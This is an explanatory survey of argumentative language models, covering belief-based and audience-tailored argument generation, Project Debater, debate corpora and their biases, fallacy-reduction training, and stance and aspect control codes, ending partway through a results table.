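# Argumentative language models and belief-based argument generation

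## Arguments, audiences and text generators

An argumentative language model is a computer program that writes arguments. Given a controversial topic such as whaling or the minimum wage, it produces a statement for or against, usually with a reason. Developers make one by further training a general-purpose text generator on a large collection of arguments, most often from debate websites. These models are part of computational argumentation, a branch of language technology that develops software to find, evaluate and write arguments.

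Belief-based generation steers such a model with a description of what somebody believes. Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the task in *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, where a system is given a topic and a set of beliefs and generates a claim that fits both. They hoped for systems that "bring people together", but also pointed out that anyone who can tune arguments to particular people can try to manipulate those people.

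### The parts of an argument

In one test case, the topic was whaling and the system had to write for a person who supports environmental protection. It generated a text condemning whaling on the grounds that the practice "causes great harm to the environment" and that the animals caught in it have their lives cut short by being eaten alive.

The *claim* is the statement an argument puts forward, here that whaling is a bad practice. The *premises* are the reasons for the claim, here that whaling damages the environment and makes animals suffer. Alshomary (2023) calls the claim the "conclusion" in *Audience-Aware Argument Generation*. The line between claim and premise is blurry in real texts, and Alshomary and colleagues count the whole whaling passage, including the reasons, as a generated claim.

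The *stance* is the side taken on a topic, pro or con. This example contains two easily confused stances. The text is con whaling, and the person it was written for is pro environmental protection. The system received only the person's stance as input, and the text's stance had to follow from it.

An *aspect* is a particular point on which an argument is based. The whaling text is based on two, the environment and cruelty. Someone with the same stance could instead argue from the cost of subsidising a whaling fleet, which would be a different aspect. The *audience* is whoever the argument is meant for, in this case one person for whom the system has only a list of stances.

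The passage leaves out the assumption that a practice which harms the environment ought to stop. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for an assumption that connects a premise to a claim. People often leave warrants unstated, and researchers who build generators mostly work with a simpler scheme of claims and premises. But when a warrant is unstated, the audience has to supply it. An environmentalist does so without noticing, while a reader in a whaling town may reject the warrant and so have no reason to accept the claim, even if the premise is true.

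### How a language model writes

A language model is a probability distribution over what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

In the lecture *Argument Generation*, Wachsmuth works through a toy model that has only two words, "fish" and "people", and predicts each word from the previous one alone. After "fish", the next word is "people" with probability 0.8 and "fish" with probability 0.2. After "people", it is "fish" with probability 0.6 and "people" with probability 0.4. Starting from "fish", the continuation "people fish" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, while "fish people" has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A modern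 model has tens of thousands of tokens and uses a neural network to compute the probabilities from a long stretch of preceding text.

The probabilities come from training. In *pre-training*, developers run the network over an enormous collection of ordinary, unlabelled text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose. The weights start from their pre-trained values, so the model keeps its grammar and general vocabulary while its probabilities shift towards the new material.

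A language model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a decoding method picks one at each step. Suppose that after "Whaling is a" a model gives "cruel" 0.4, "sport" 0.3 and "tradition" 0.2, with the last 0.1 spread over thousands of other tokens. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, here "cruel", and tends to produce repetitive, bland prose. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which gives livelier text but occasionally picks an absurd, improbable token. Two common methods reduce this risk by excluding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 leaves "cruel" and "sport". Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.9 leaves all three named words. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities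 and draw from them.

Because of sampling, the same model with the same input can generate an argument against whaling on one run and an argument for it on the next. A single argument that comes out as intended is therefore weak evidence that a steering method works.

### Three places to steer

*Conditioning* means giving a model extra input or pressure so that its text has a chosen property. Formally, each factor P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) becomes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, c), where c is the property, such as a topic, a side or an audience. The property c can enter in three places.

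A developer can give a model a desired property through its training data. Alshomary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on the args.me collection of debate-site arguments, and the model then wrote argumentative text by default. The effect is lasting and applies to everything the model writes, but a developer who wants a different property needs different data and another training run.

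It can enter through the prompt, the text that the model continues. In the same system, the prompt was the topic shortened to a noun phrase, so "is abortion wrong?" became "abortion". A prompt is easy to change, but the generated text can drift from it.

Or it can enter at the generation step, while the model is producing tokens. The weights and the prompt stay as they are, and a second procedure interferes with the choice of the next token. One general recipe, which Alshomary describes in the thesis, scores a candidate text y for an input x as

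log P(y | x) + λ₁s₁(x, y) + λ₂s₂(x, y) + …

Each s is a scoring function for one desired property, and each λ sets that property's weight relative to fluency. Alshomary and colleagues used a different method at this step, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), to bring in the person's beliefs. In their example, which is again about whaling, the model produces "sport" on the first pass. After an adjustment towards the vocabulary of someone who favours environmental protection and opposes torture, it produces "cruel".

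### What an argument needs beyond fluent text

A news summary or a product description can succeed by being fluent and on topic. An argument also needs a side, a reason that bears on the claim, and someone to convince, and fluent text can lack any of these. When Alshomary and colleagues ran their model on the topic of whaling without specifying any beliefs, it produced the statement that whaling is a sport because it involves a lot of exertion and skill. The statement has a claim and a reason that fits it, but the human judges could not tell from it whether its author would be for or against environmental protection. It is also hard to say whom the statement should persuade, or of what.

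Argument theorists have long held that an argument needs someone to convince. This research uses the version of that idea in Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser's *Strategic manoeuvring in argumentative discourse* (1999). On their account, a speaker who wants to settle a disagreement chooses which of the available points to raise (the topical potential), how to meet what the listeners care about (audience demand), and how to put it (presentational devices). Alshomary and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about Donald Trump's presidency, where the possible points include immigration, health care and taxes. A speaker addressing middle-class workers would raise the tax plan and describe a president who hurt the poor and the middle class while the rich gained.

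In a later summary of the theory, *Strategic Maneuvering* (2006), van Eemeren and Houtlosser stress that these choices usually work together in practice. On their account, a speaker who manoeuvres is trying to be both effective and reasonable. If the speaker breaks the rules of a critical discussion in order to persuade, the manoeuvre has "derailed" and is a fallacy. The boundary depends on the setting, so an appeal to authority that is acceptable in a courtroom may not be in a public debate. On this theory, adapting to an audience is a normal part of arguing, and only some ways of doing it are wrong.

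### Generators built by hand

The first argument generators made these choices in separate stages. In the classic sequence Wachsmuth gives, text planning selects and orders the content, sentence planning groups it into sentences and chooses words, and linguistic realization handles grammar and spelling. The input was symbolic knowledge that a programmer had entered by hand.

Several of these programs had a model of the reader. *Deciding What Not to Say*, by McConachy, Korb and Zukerman at Monash University, described a system called NAG that tried out an argument before presenting it. NAG represented the user's beliefs as linked probabilities, computed how the premises would change them, and used the result to choose how to present the argument. *Using Argumentation Strategies in Automated Argument Generation*, by Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, added conditions for choosing between strategies,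 such as reasoning by cases, reasoning from a hypothesis, or going straight from premises to the goal. In the same period, Floriana Grasso and colleagues built a system that argued with people about healthy eating.

Giuseppe Carenini and Johanna Moore went further and tested their program, GEA, on people. GEA generated arguments that something was good or bad for a particular user. It used a numerical model of the user's preferences, in which each attribute of an option carries a weight, so a user who cares most about location would get a different case for a house than one who cares about size. Their paper *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument* (2001) describes a way to measure the effect of this tailoring with real users. In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), they report that conciseness made a significant difference to how well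 an argument worked, while the benefit of tailoring was "only marginally confirmed", though they add that other researchers' tests had since given it more support. Carenini also warned that persuasive software could soon become a powerful tool of social influence and called for thorough testing before anyone used it.

Alshomary and colleagues note that these systems had user models but ran on a limited scale. This is not surprising, since someone had to write down the facts about each subject before a program could argue about it.

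### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater, which began in 2012, debated people in live events. At its public debut in February 2019, it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a debating champion, after fifteen minutes of preparation. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

The system took most of its material from newspapers. Before any debate, it split about 400 million articles into sentences and indexed them by their words and by the concepts and names they mention. Once it had a motion, it pulled out sentences likely to contain arguments, ranked them with neural networks and classified which side each one supported. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim said that a piece of text had to be relevant, argue something and support the right side. The system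 looked for both claims and evidence, meaning sentences that give some indication of whether a claim is true. It also searched for the opponent's likely points.

A second source was a store of general arguments that people had written or edited and sorted by theme. For instance, a debate about banning almost anything can use the argument that bans create black markets. A third component turned the opponent's speech into text, checked which anticipated points had come up, and picked replies. The last component assembled the speech by removing duplicates, grouping the remaining arguments by similarity, finding a theme for each group, smoothing the wording and placing the paragraphs in a fixed template.

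Across 78 motions, sentences mined from the newspapers made up 41.8 percent of the words and the hand-written store 27.0 percent. Canned phrases accounted for another 17.6 percent, and rebuttal for nearly all the rest. None of the components held a description of the listeners. (The later Moral Debater adapted this machinery to choose arguments by their moral content.)

Slonim and colleagues compared Project Debater's opening speeches with those of other systems, including GPT-2 fine-tuned to write speeches. Fifteen raters read each speech without knowing its source and rated how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Project Debater scored significantly higher than every other automatic system and significantly lower than human experts. This was good evidence in 2021 that careful retrieval worked better than free generation, but it is poor evidence now because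 GPT-2 was a small, early model.

The system's errors are more useful than its scores for understanding the method. On a motion about increasing the use of artificial insemination, the system included arguments about livestock. It sometimes assigned a sentence to the wrong side of the debate. It also produced less text when the newspapers contained little relevant material. Its speeches averaged 793 words in total on the motions where it did worst, compared with 1,496 where it did best.

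### Finding sentences and writing them

A retrieval system like Project Debater builds its speeches only from sentences that people have already written, with light rephrasing, and a sceptic could look up the source article for each mined sentence. An argumentative language model instead composes text token by token, so it can produce an argument even when no collection contains a suitable one on the topic, but that argument may have no source. The whaling text, for example, falsely claims that whalers eat whales alive, and the model had no mechanism for checking that claim against the facts.

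The two kinds of system also differ in how closely they can tailor arguments to an audience. A retrieval system can only select from existing arguments, so if no journalist ever made the case against whaling in terms that would appeal to, say, a devout fisherman, the system cannot make it either. A language model generates its text word by word, and a description of one person can influence every word.

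## What makes a language model argumentative

Further training on argument text makes a language model argumentative. Alshomary and colleagues used this training because they wanted to generate claims, and a standard language model was "not enough". GPT-2 had learned from many kinds of web pages, so it might continue the word "abortion" with an encyclopedia entry or a news report, and only sometimes with an argument.

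Systems that only label or analyse existing text fall outside the definition, though they may use the same type of network as models that write essays. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), for example, the models read a sentence and a topic and had to answer "For", "Against" or "No argument". *AMELIA* (2025) describes further training of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for argument mining, which means finding arguments and their parts in a text. The resulting model is also excluded because it analyses arguments, even though it was trained on them.

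A retrieval debater such as Project Debater selects sentences that people have written. In *The workweek is the best time to start a family*, Gretz, Bilu and colleagues (2020) measured how far generation departs from this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on claims and comparing 169 of its outputs with a large store of human claims on the same topics. Only 20 closely matched a human claim in meaning. Generation and selection also combine well. The same team had the model write 20 texts per topic, then used a classifier to pick the seven most claim-like.

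A general chat model can also argue if a user asks it to. Its developers trained it to follow many kinds of instructions, so it can write a speech against whaling or a recipe. The boundary between argumentative and general models was clear in 2021, when GPT-2 could not reliably follow instructions. It is much less clear now, because a general model may generate arguments without special training.

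### Where the arguments come from

Alshomary and colleagues trained their model on args.me. In *args.me corpus*, Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues count 387,740 arguments in one release, 338,620 (87 percent) of them from Debate.org. Almost all the rest are from Debatewise, IDebate.org and Debatepedia. Each entry has a conclusion, the text of an argument, and a label marking the text as pro or con. The developers extracted all this automatically, using rules written for each site.

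*Dataset Card for the corpus*, by Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues, includes a sample entry from the cleaned version, which has 382,545 arguments. The conclusion is "Science is the best!", the label is con, and the argument begins "Science is aright I guess, but Physical Education (P.E) is better". It ends with "Only 500 words", apparently a remark about the debate's length limit. A model that learns to predict such text also learns its spelling mistakes and remarks about debate rules. Ajjour and colleagues crawled the source sites in mid-2019, so the corpus contains nothing on later events.

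Debate.org users could describe themselves in a profile, but what they entered is not always believable, and more than 200 have a listed age of 118. In *Argument from Old Man's View*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020) split users into younger and older groups at age 23 to keep the groups balanced. This suggests that the Debate.org users who wrote most of args.me were very young.

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to argue against it, and can give an award to the most convincing replies. Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022), in *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, report that Webis-CMV-20, a widely used collection from the forum, contains over 3.6 million arguments from roughly 65,000 debates. The award is a valuable label because it records a reply's effect on a reader, whereas args.me records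 only which side an argument takes. But that reader asked to hear the other view, so a reply that convinces them may not convince someone who didn't ask. The format also skews the text towards rebuttal.

UC Santa Cruz's *Internet Argument Corpus* is smaller. Its second version has about 482,000 posts from political forums, 414,000 of them from 4forums and the rest from ConvinceMe and CreateDebate. The labels cover topic and stance and, for 4forums, how posts respond to each other. The corpus has no information about the users. A model trained on it, like one trained on args.me, would mostly learn how people argue on one website.

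*OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects 3.5 million documents that American high school and college debaters used in organised competitions between 2014 and 2022. Debaters call these documents cards. Each card has an excerpt from a published source, such as a journal article or a news report, under a "tag", a one-line statement of what the debater wants the excerpt to prove. The debater writes the tag and underlines the useful passages in the excerpt, which a professor or a journalist wrote. Further labels give the side, the type of argument and the speech in which the card belongs.

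Debaters often write the tag first and look for evidence afterwards, so the material leaves out a lot that would weaken the point. Roush and colleagues also report that top-level competition rewards citing critical theory, poststructuralism and related schools, and that right-wing thinkers are mostly marginal. Both of the cards they print as examples contain predictions of human extinction, one from capitalism and the other from biodiversity loss. Debaters copy each other's cards. The biodiversity card has a duplicate count of 122, and removing near-duplicates shrank one version of the collection from 2.6 million documents to about 693,000.

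Hugging Face, which hosts the corpus, delisted it in May 2026 because its metadata exposed debaters' names and schools. The corpus returned at the end of July without 26 columns of identifying data. The text of the cards is unchanged, so a determined person could still match a card to the public website where the debaters posted it.

### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning on any of these corpora uses the same objective as pre-training. For a text of m tokens, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss:

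L = −(1/m) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)]

Each term is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that the human writer used. Suppose that after "Whaling is a", the model gives "cruel" a probability of 0.4 and "tradition" 0.2. The next token then adds −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 to the sum if the writer put "cruel", and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if the writer put "tradition". Researchers often report the exponential of L, called *perplexity*, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict.

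Nothing in the formula refers to truth, to logic or to which side is right, and its effect on sides is worth working out. Suppose that 60 percent of the texts on whaling condemn it, 40 percent defend it, and a single word gives the side away. A model that puts probability p on the condemning word has an expected loss of

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. A model that condemned whaling 99 percent of the time would have a loss of about 1.85. Training therefore pushes the model to take each side about as often as the corpus does, and penalises it for holding one position consistently. The developer can avoid this by labelling each argument in the training text with its side, but plain fine-tuning on arguments produces a model that argues both ways.

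The same reasoning applies to facts. If many debaters repeat a false statistic, a model reduces its loss by repeating it as well.

### What GPT-2 learned from arguments, and what it did not

Alshomary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 400,000 arguments from args.me. Given the topic of abortion and no beliefs to steer it, the model wrote that "abortionists are not the only ones who are against abortion". The sentence has the subject and tone of a debate post but makes no sense, and human judges could not tell what stance the text took on abortion.

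They did not test GPT-2 without the extra training, so we cannot tell from their results how much the 400,000 arguments contributed. Holtermann and colleagues compared models before and after such training and found that perplexity on a set of argumentative sentences fell, as expected if the models had learned the genre. But the test sentences came from Debate.org, as does most of args.me, so part of the drop may be due to familiarity with that site.

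In experiments by Gretz and colleagues, the length, form and mix of fact and opinion in a model's output all seem to follow the training text closely. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 55,024 short claims from newspapers and another on 10,669 longer arguments rated high in quality. The newspaper model's texts averaged 12.4 tokens and the other model's averaged 23. In samples of 200 texts from each, annotators classed 105 from the newspaper model as opinion and 46 as factual, compared with 63 and 70 for the other model. For the comparison of opinion and fact, the newspaper model also received the first sentence of the topic's Wikipedia article.

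More argument text was not always better. Merging all the sources raised the share of texts that annotators found plausible from 75.4 to 78.9 percent, but the share that were plausible and took a side fell from 68 to 62.3 percent.

The model's knowledge of the world came from GPT-2's pre-training rather than from learning how people argue. In 2020 the team asked it for claims about subsidising the development of COVID-19 drugs, a topic too recent for the pre-training data. Only 4 of 20 texts were coherent and relevant. Many of the others were about HIV, and one called for criminalising artificial sweeteners in food. On the main test topics, more than half of the implausible texts seemed to contradict common sense, often by linking unrelated things, such as the workweek and starting a family in the paper's title.

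A professional debater checked some of the factual claims. Of 23 from the newspaper model, 13 were true, 4 were false, and the rest turned out not to be factual claims. Of 40 from the other model, 21 were true, 3 were false, and many of the rest mixed fact and opinion. The samples are tiny, but two of the newspaper model's four false claims were commonly repeated ones, including one about the dangers of flu vaccination, which fits what the loss rewards.

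### Prejudice in debate text

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth looked for social bias in Debate.org, ChangeMyView and the Internet Argument Corpus. They trained a separate set of word vectors on each. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers then applied a standard measure, the Word Embedding Association Test. One version takes pleasant words such as "freedom" and unpleasant ones such as "hatred", and computes how much closer each lies to European-American names than to African-American names. The score is

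(mean for pleasant words − mean for unpleasant words) ÷ standard deviation over all these words

Zero means no difference, and a positive score means that the pleasant words lie closer to the European-American names.

Of the debate corpora, Debate.org had the highest bias scores in almost every test and the Internet Argument Corpus had the lowest on average. On three tests of ethnicity, Debate.org scored between 0.41 and 0.58, while vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, scored between 1.38 and 1.58. Debate.org slightly exceeded Common Crawl only in linking science with men and the arts with women (1.31 against 1.28). By this measure, debate sites were mostly less biased than the general web text used in pre-training.

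Spliethöver and Wachsmuth point out that the measure is crude. In one ethnicity test, European-American names appeared about 55 times as often in the corpora as African-American ones, so some of the scores depend on very few occurrences. Names can also be associated with particular people. "Sarah" often appeared next to "Palin" on Debate.org, and so picked up associations with Republican politics.

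Biased text does not necessarily produce a biased model, so Holtermann and colleagues tested models for bias directly. They collected sentences about Muslims and queer people from Debate.org. Annotators marked 35 percent of the 1,860 sentences about Muslims and 42 percent of the 862 about queer people as expressing a stereotype. For each stereotyped sentence, the researchers made a copy with the group swapped, so that "All Muslims are terrorists" became "All Christians are terrorists". A model has a measurable bias if its perplexity is consistently lower on the stereotyped versions, meaning that it predicts them more easily. GPT-2, for instance, had a perplexity of 218 on a sentence saying that what is normal for gay people is immoral, and 363 on the same sentence about straight people.

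They ran this test on four models, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and DialoGPT, before and after training on 300,000 arguments from args.me or from ChangeMyView. RoBERTa hardly changed. The bias against Muslims grew in GPT-2 and DialoGPT. DialoGPT, a conversational model, had the largest shift. It started with a significant bias *against* the stereotypes about queer people and ended with a bias towards those stereotypes, whichever corpus it trained on.

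So training on argument text can make a model more prejudiced, though it does not always do so. The experiment does not show whether the arguing itself contributes to this. A comparison with models trained on ordinary forum chat would have helped, since people may write the same things about Muslims there.

The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. The researchers trained small add-on networks on text in which they had swapped the groups, such as "muslim" for "christian". This made the bias insignificant in nearly every case where BERT or GPT-2 had started with a significant one. Combining debiasing with argumentative training was harder. BERT's bias against Muslims became insignificant in three of four set-ups when the debiasing network came before the argument network, but in only one when the order was reversed.

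### Fallacies

A fallacy is an error of reasoning, such as concluding that vitamins prevent flu because one takes them and has never had it. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words. They used GPT-4 to look for fallacies in the arguments the models wrote for 400 test items. It found fallacies in 34.5 percent of Llama-2's arguments and 32.5 percent of Mistral's, most often a generalisation from too little evidence.

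The models' fallacies cannot be attributed to the training arguments, because the same models without fine-tuning had fallacy rates of 55 and 38 percent when simply asked to argue on 100 topics. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the rates, although the test sets differ. The training arguments were short and curated. Text from Debate.org might well have a worse effect, but this study provides no evidence either way.

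Mouchel and colleagues then tried *preference training*, the method that other developers have since used to reward models for changing minds. They had ChatGPT write four fallacious versions of every training argument, which gave 7,872 pairs of a sound argument and a fallacious one. Preference training raises the probability of the sound argument relative to the fallacious one. Next-token training cannot do this because it contains only examples to imitate.

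Four standard versions of the method helped only modestly. The best reduced the rate to 26 percent for Llama-2 and 27.75 percent for Mistral, and one made Mistral slightly worse. The team's own version adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The classification term trains the model to identify which of 13 types of fallacy an argument contains, with more weight on the common types. This lowered the fallacy rates to 17 percent for Llama-2 and 19.5 percent for Mistral. Nearly all of Llama-2's improvement was in faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5 to 7 percent. Appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 1 to 2.5 percent.

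The training transferred poorly to 100 topics from Debatepedia, where Llama-2 produced fallacies in 58 percent of its arguments after ordinary fine-tuning and 45 percent after the new method. Prompting without any training did about as well on the original kind of topic. When the researchers defined fallacies in the prompt, gave two examples and told the untrained models to avoid them, the fallacy rate fell from 55 to 21 percent for Llama-2 and from 38 to 18 percent for Mistral.

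All these rates depend on GPT-4's judgement. The majority of crowd workers agreed with it 95.5 percent of the time, but they were shown its verdict and only had to accept or reject it, which probably inflated the agreement.

### Whether a special corpus still helps

If prompting a model with a paragraph of instructions works nearly as well as training it, it is fair to ask what argument corpora are still useful for. In *ArgBench*, the broadest comparison, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) put 46 argumentation tasks from 33 datasets into one format. On five of the tasks, they compared GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model that they only prompted, with smaller open models that they fine-tuned. The best of the smaller models was Mistral-22b, which they fine-tuned either on the task in question or on all the other argumentation tasks.

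| Task | GPT-4.1, prompted | Mistral-22b, trained on the task | Mistral-22b, trained on the other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking the argumentative parts of a text | 0.212 | 0.270 | 0.167 |
| Judging how similar two arguments are | 0.441 | 0.636 | 0.468 |
| Rating an argument's quality | 0.504 | 0.554 | 0.529 |
| Detecting personal attacks | 0.867 | 0.912 | 0.890 |
| Writing counterarguments | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
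| Average | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.569 |

Training on the exact task clearly helps, but more than half of the total gain comes from judging similarity, which requires a model to learn a four-way scale specific to one dataset. Mistral-22b trained on arguments in general performs as well as GPT-4.1, a much larger model, does without this training.

The relevant task for an argumentative language model is writing counterarguments, here to posts from ChangeMyView, and the difference on that task is 0.004. The score measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reply that a person wrote, so a good reply that made a different point would score lower. Human ratings were more informative. On a five-point scale for argumentativeness, raters gave Mistral-22b 3.49 after training on this task and 2.68 after training on the others. Unfortunately, Ajjour and colleagues showed the raters only outputs from fine-tuned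 models, so the most important comparison, with a prompted general model, is missing.

Roush and colleagues ran something close to that comparison on OpenDebateEvidence, asking models to write a debater's tag for a piece of evidence. The best fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B wrote more like a debater than Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude did, sharing more words with the real tags (37.2 percent on the usual overlap measure, against 32.5 and 31.2). But GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the fine-tuned model's tags lowest for general quality, at 8.2 out of 10, against 8.5 for Gemini and 8.7 for Claude. The fine-tuned model had a small lead on how well its tags supported the argument.

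The case for specialised training is strongest in argument analysis. *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (2026) still describes fine-tuned models as the standard in argument mining, though they need a lot of carefully labelled data. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), a small fine-tuned model reached 95 percent validity in reconstructing arguments, well ahead of general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also still build general-purpose argument models, such as *ArgInstruct* (2025), which is trained on instructions for many argumentation tasks rather than on debate posts.

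The case for training a model on a special corpus to write arguments is now weak. Such training can still teach a small, cheap model the habits of a particular community, or fit a model to a format that is hard to describe in a prompt. But there is no good evidence that it makes a strong general model argue better, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The term "argumentative language model" therefore describes how a system was built more than what it can do. A general model with a one-line instruction can now pick a side and give reasons for it, which GPT-2 could not reliably do even after training on 400,000 arguments.

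## Choosing the side and the point: stance and aspect control

A language model fine-tuned on unlabelled debate text takes each side about as often as its corpus does, so someone who wants a case against nuclear power may get one in favour. Developers can fix this by adding a label, called a *control code*, to each training text to show which side it takes.

### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied this idea to a general text generator with 1.63 billion parameters. They put a code c in front of every stretch of training text, and the model learned to predict each token from the code as well as from the tokens before it:

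p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The training is otherwise the same. The code is the first token of the sequence, and the network processes it like any other word. Most of the codes were easy to produce because they recorded where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the words "A knife" and the code for horror stories, CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. With the code for reviews, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0.

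The same method can control stance, but a model trained with codes also learns the labelling errors. If all the texts about whaling marked CON condemn it, the model's loss is lowest when it always condemns whaling after that code. If one in five of those texts defends whaling instead, the loss is lowest when the model condemns it 80 percent of the time.

### From web pages to "Nuclear Energy CON cancer"

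In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) fine-tuned CTRL on codes that combine a topic, a stance and an aspect. Given "Nuclear Energy CON cancer", their model wrote that studies show a higher cancer risk for people who live next to nuclear power plants.

Web pages don't come with such codes, so the team had to create them. For each of eight topics, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, they retrieved up to 1.5 million documents each from Common Crawl (web pages) and Reddit (comments). They split these into sentences and dropped any that did not mention the topic or a synonym. One classifier then separated arguments from other sentences, and another marked each argument as pro or con.

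Finding the aspect was harder. The instructions defined it as the main reason a sentence gives for its side, in as few words as possible. When two experts marked aspects freely, they often disagreed about the exact words (an agreement score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect). So the team had a model suggest candidates, and eight crowd workers per sentence chose among them. Agreement between crowd workers and experts reached 0.67. This produced 5,032 labelled arguments, enough to train a model to detect aspects in the rest. For nuclear energy, the most common aspects were cost, accident and waste.

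Each training document grouped sentences with the same topic, stance and aspect, such as con sentences about nuclear energy and cancer. Documents contained between 15 and 1,500 sentences. With up to 100,000 sentences for each side of each topic, this gave 1.6 million training sentences per source. The team trained one model on each source, with the control code before every block of 256 tokens. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

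To generate an argument, a user types the code followed by a full stop or a colon. Without the punctuation, the model tended to complete the code as a sentence by adding a few words.

### How well the codes worked

The requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in 79 percent of the Reddit model's outputs and 74 percent of the Common Crawl model's, compared with 8 percent for a model trained on codes without aspects. This is strong evidence that the aspect code works, but the test only checks whether certain words appear. If the requested aspect were cancer, the test would count a sentence that mentions cancer in passing and might miss one about tumours.

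To check stance, Schiller and colleagues used a classifier to label the outputs and compared its labels with the codes. They report F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of texts generated with a PRO code that the classifier labelled pro) and precision (the share of texts labelled pro that were generated with a PRO code).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The scores were 0.78 and 0.80 for pro and 0.81 and 0.83 for con. The classifier judged that 13.8 percent of the Reddit model's outputs and 15.6 percent of the Common Crawl model's were not arguments.

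This classifier had also labelled the training data, so if it systematically mistook some kind of pro sentence for con, the model would learn the mistake and its output would be scored as correct. The outputs printed in the paper include some clear errors. Given "death penalty PRO save", the Reddit model generated the claim that the only way to be sure of not executing innocent people is to abolish the death penalty. Given "gun control PRO homicides", the Common Crawl model generated praise for armed self-defence.

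Another model scored both of these texts at about 0.95 out of 1 for argument quality. It was trained on people's answers about whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech, and its scores did not account for whether the argument took the requested side. Average scores were 0.71 for the Reddit model's arguments, 0.76 for the Common Crawl model's and 0.75 for human ones, which suggests that the generated arguments were about as good as human writing.

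Human judges were less impressed. In the version published in 2021, Schiller and colleagues had two language-technology researchers compare 100 generated arguments with human ones from debate websites. The judges found the generated argument more convincing in 29 percent of the pairs, the two equally convincing in 4 percent, and the human argument more convincing in the other 67 percent. The judges often disagreed with each other, and the human arguments were a curated set, different from the ones that scored 0.75. Still, this was the only test of persuasiveness that used people.

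### Turning an argument around

Wachsmuth and others described a counter-argument as one that discusses the same aspect from the opposite side. A code with separate parts for stance and aspect gives a simple way to generate one. To counter a CON argument, a system can detect its aspects, keep them, and switch the stance to PRO.

Schiller and colleagues tried this on a sentence of their own, an objection that nuclear power harms the environment and leaves waste that is radioactive for millennia. The detector found three aspects: waste, radioactive and environment. Given "nuclear energy PRO waste", the model generated the argument that only spent fuel rods would be left over, and that these are not very radioactive and can be reprocessed. Given "nuclear energy PRO radioactive", it generated the argument that the radioactivity would decay in about 300 years.

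Each reply addresses its assigned point, which a reply generated from the stance alone might not do. But the replies are factually weak, since spent fuel is highly radioactive. The demonstration covers only two topics and does not measure how often the recipe works. The recipe also cannot produce some good replies, such as one that concedes waste is a problem but argues that coal is worse.

### Codes for patterns of reasoning

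Two arguments can share a side and an aspect but use different reasoning. *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) added codes for *argument schemes*, or recurring patterns of inference. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued 60 of them, and ArgU started from six, including arguments from consequences, authority, and a rule or principle. For example, "access to abortion is important for reproductive rights" is an argument from consequences, and adding "reproductive rights advocates say" to the start makes it an argument from authority.

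ArgU also takes a list of facts to use, and one version writes a template before the argument. In one example, this version received the facts "mandatory death sentence" and "human rights", the scheme code for a principle, and the stance con. It first wrote a template saying that one is a violation of the other, with placeholders for the two facts, and then filled them in. With the stance pro, it wrote that a mandatory death sentence is *not* a violation. The corpus has 69,428 arguments on six topics, and all but 1,700 are for training. Most of the arguments came from the collection built for the aspect codes, and a classifier assigned most of the scheme labels.

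Two evaluators judged 50 examples from each of four versions of the model:

| Codes used in training | Right stance | Right scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stance only | 84% | 79% |
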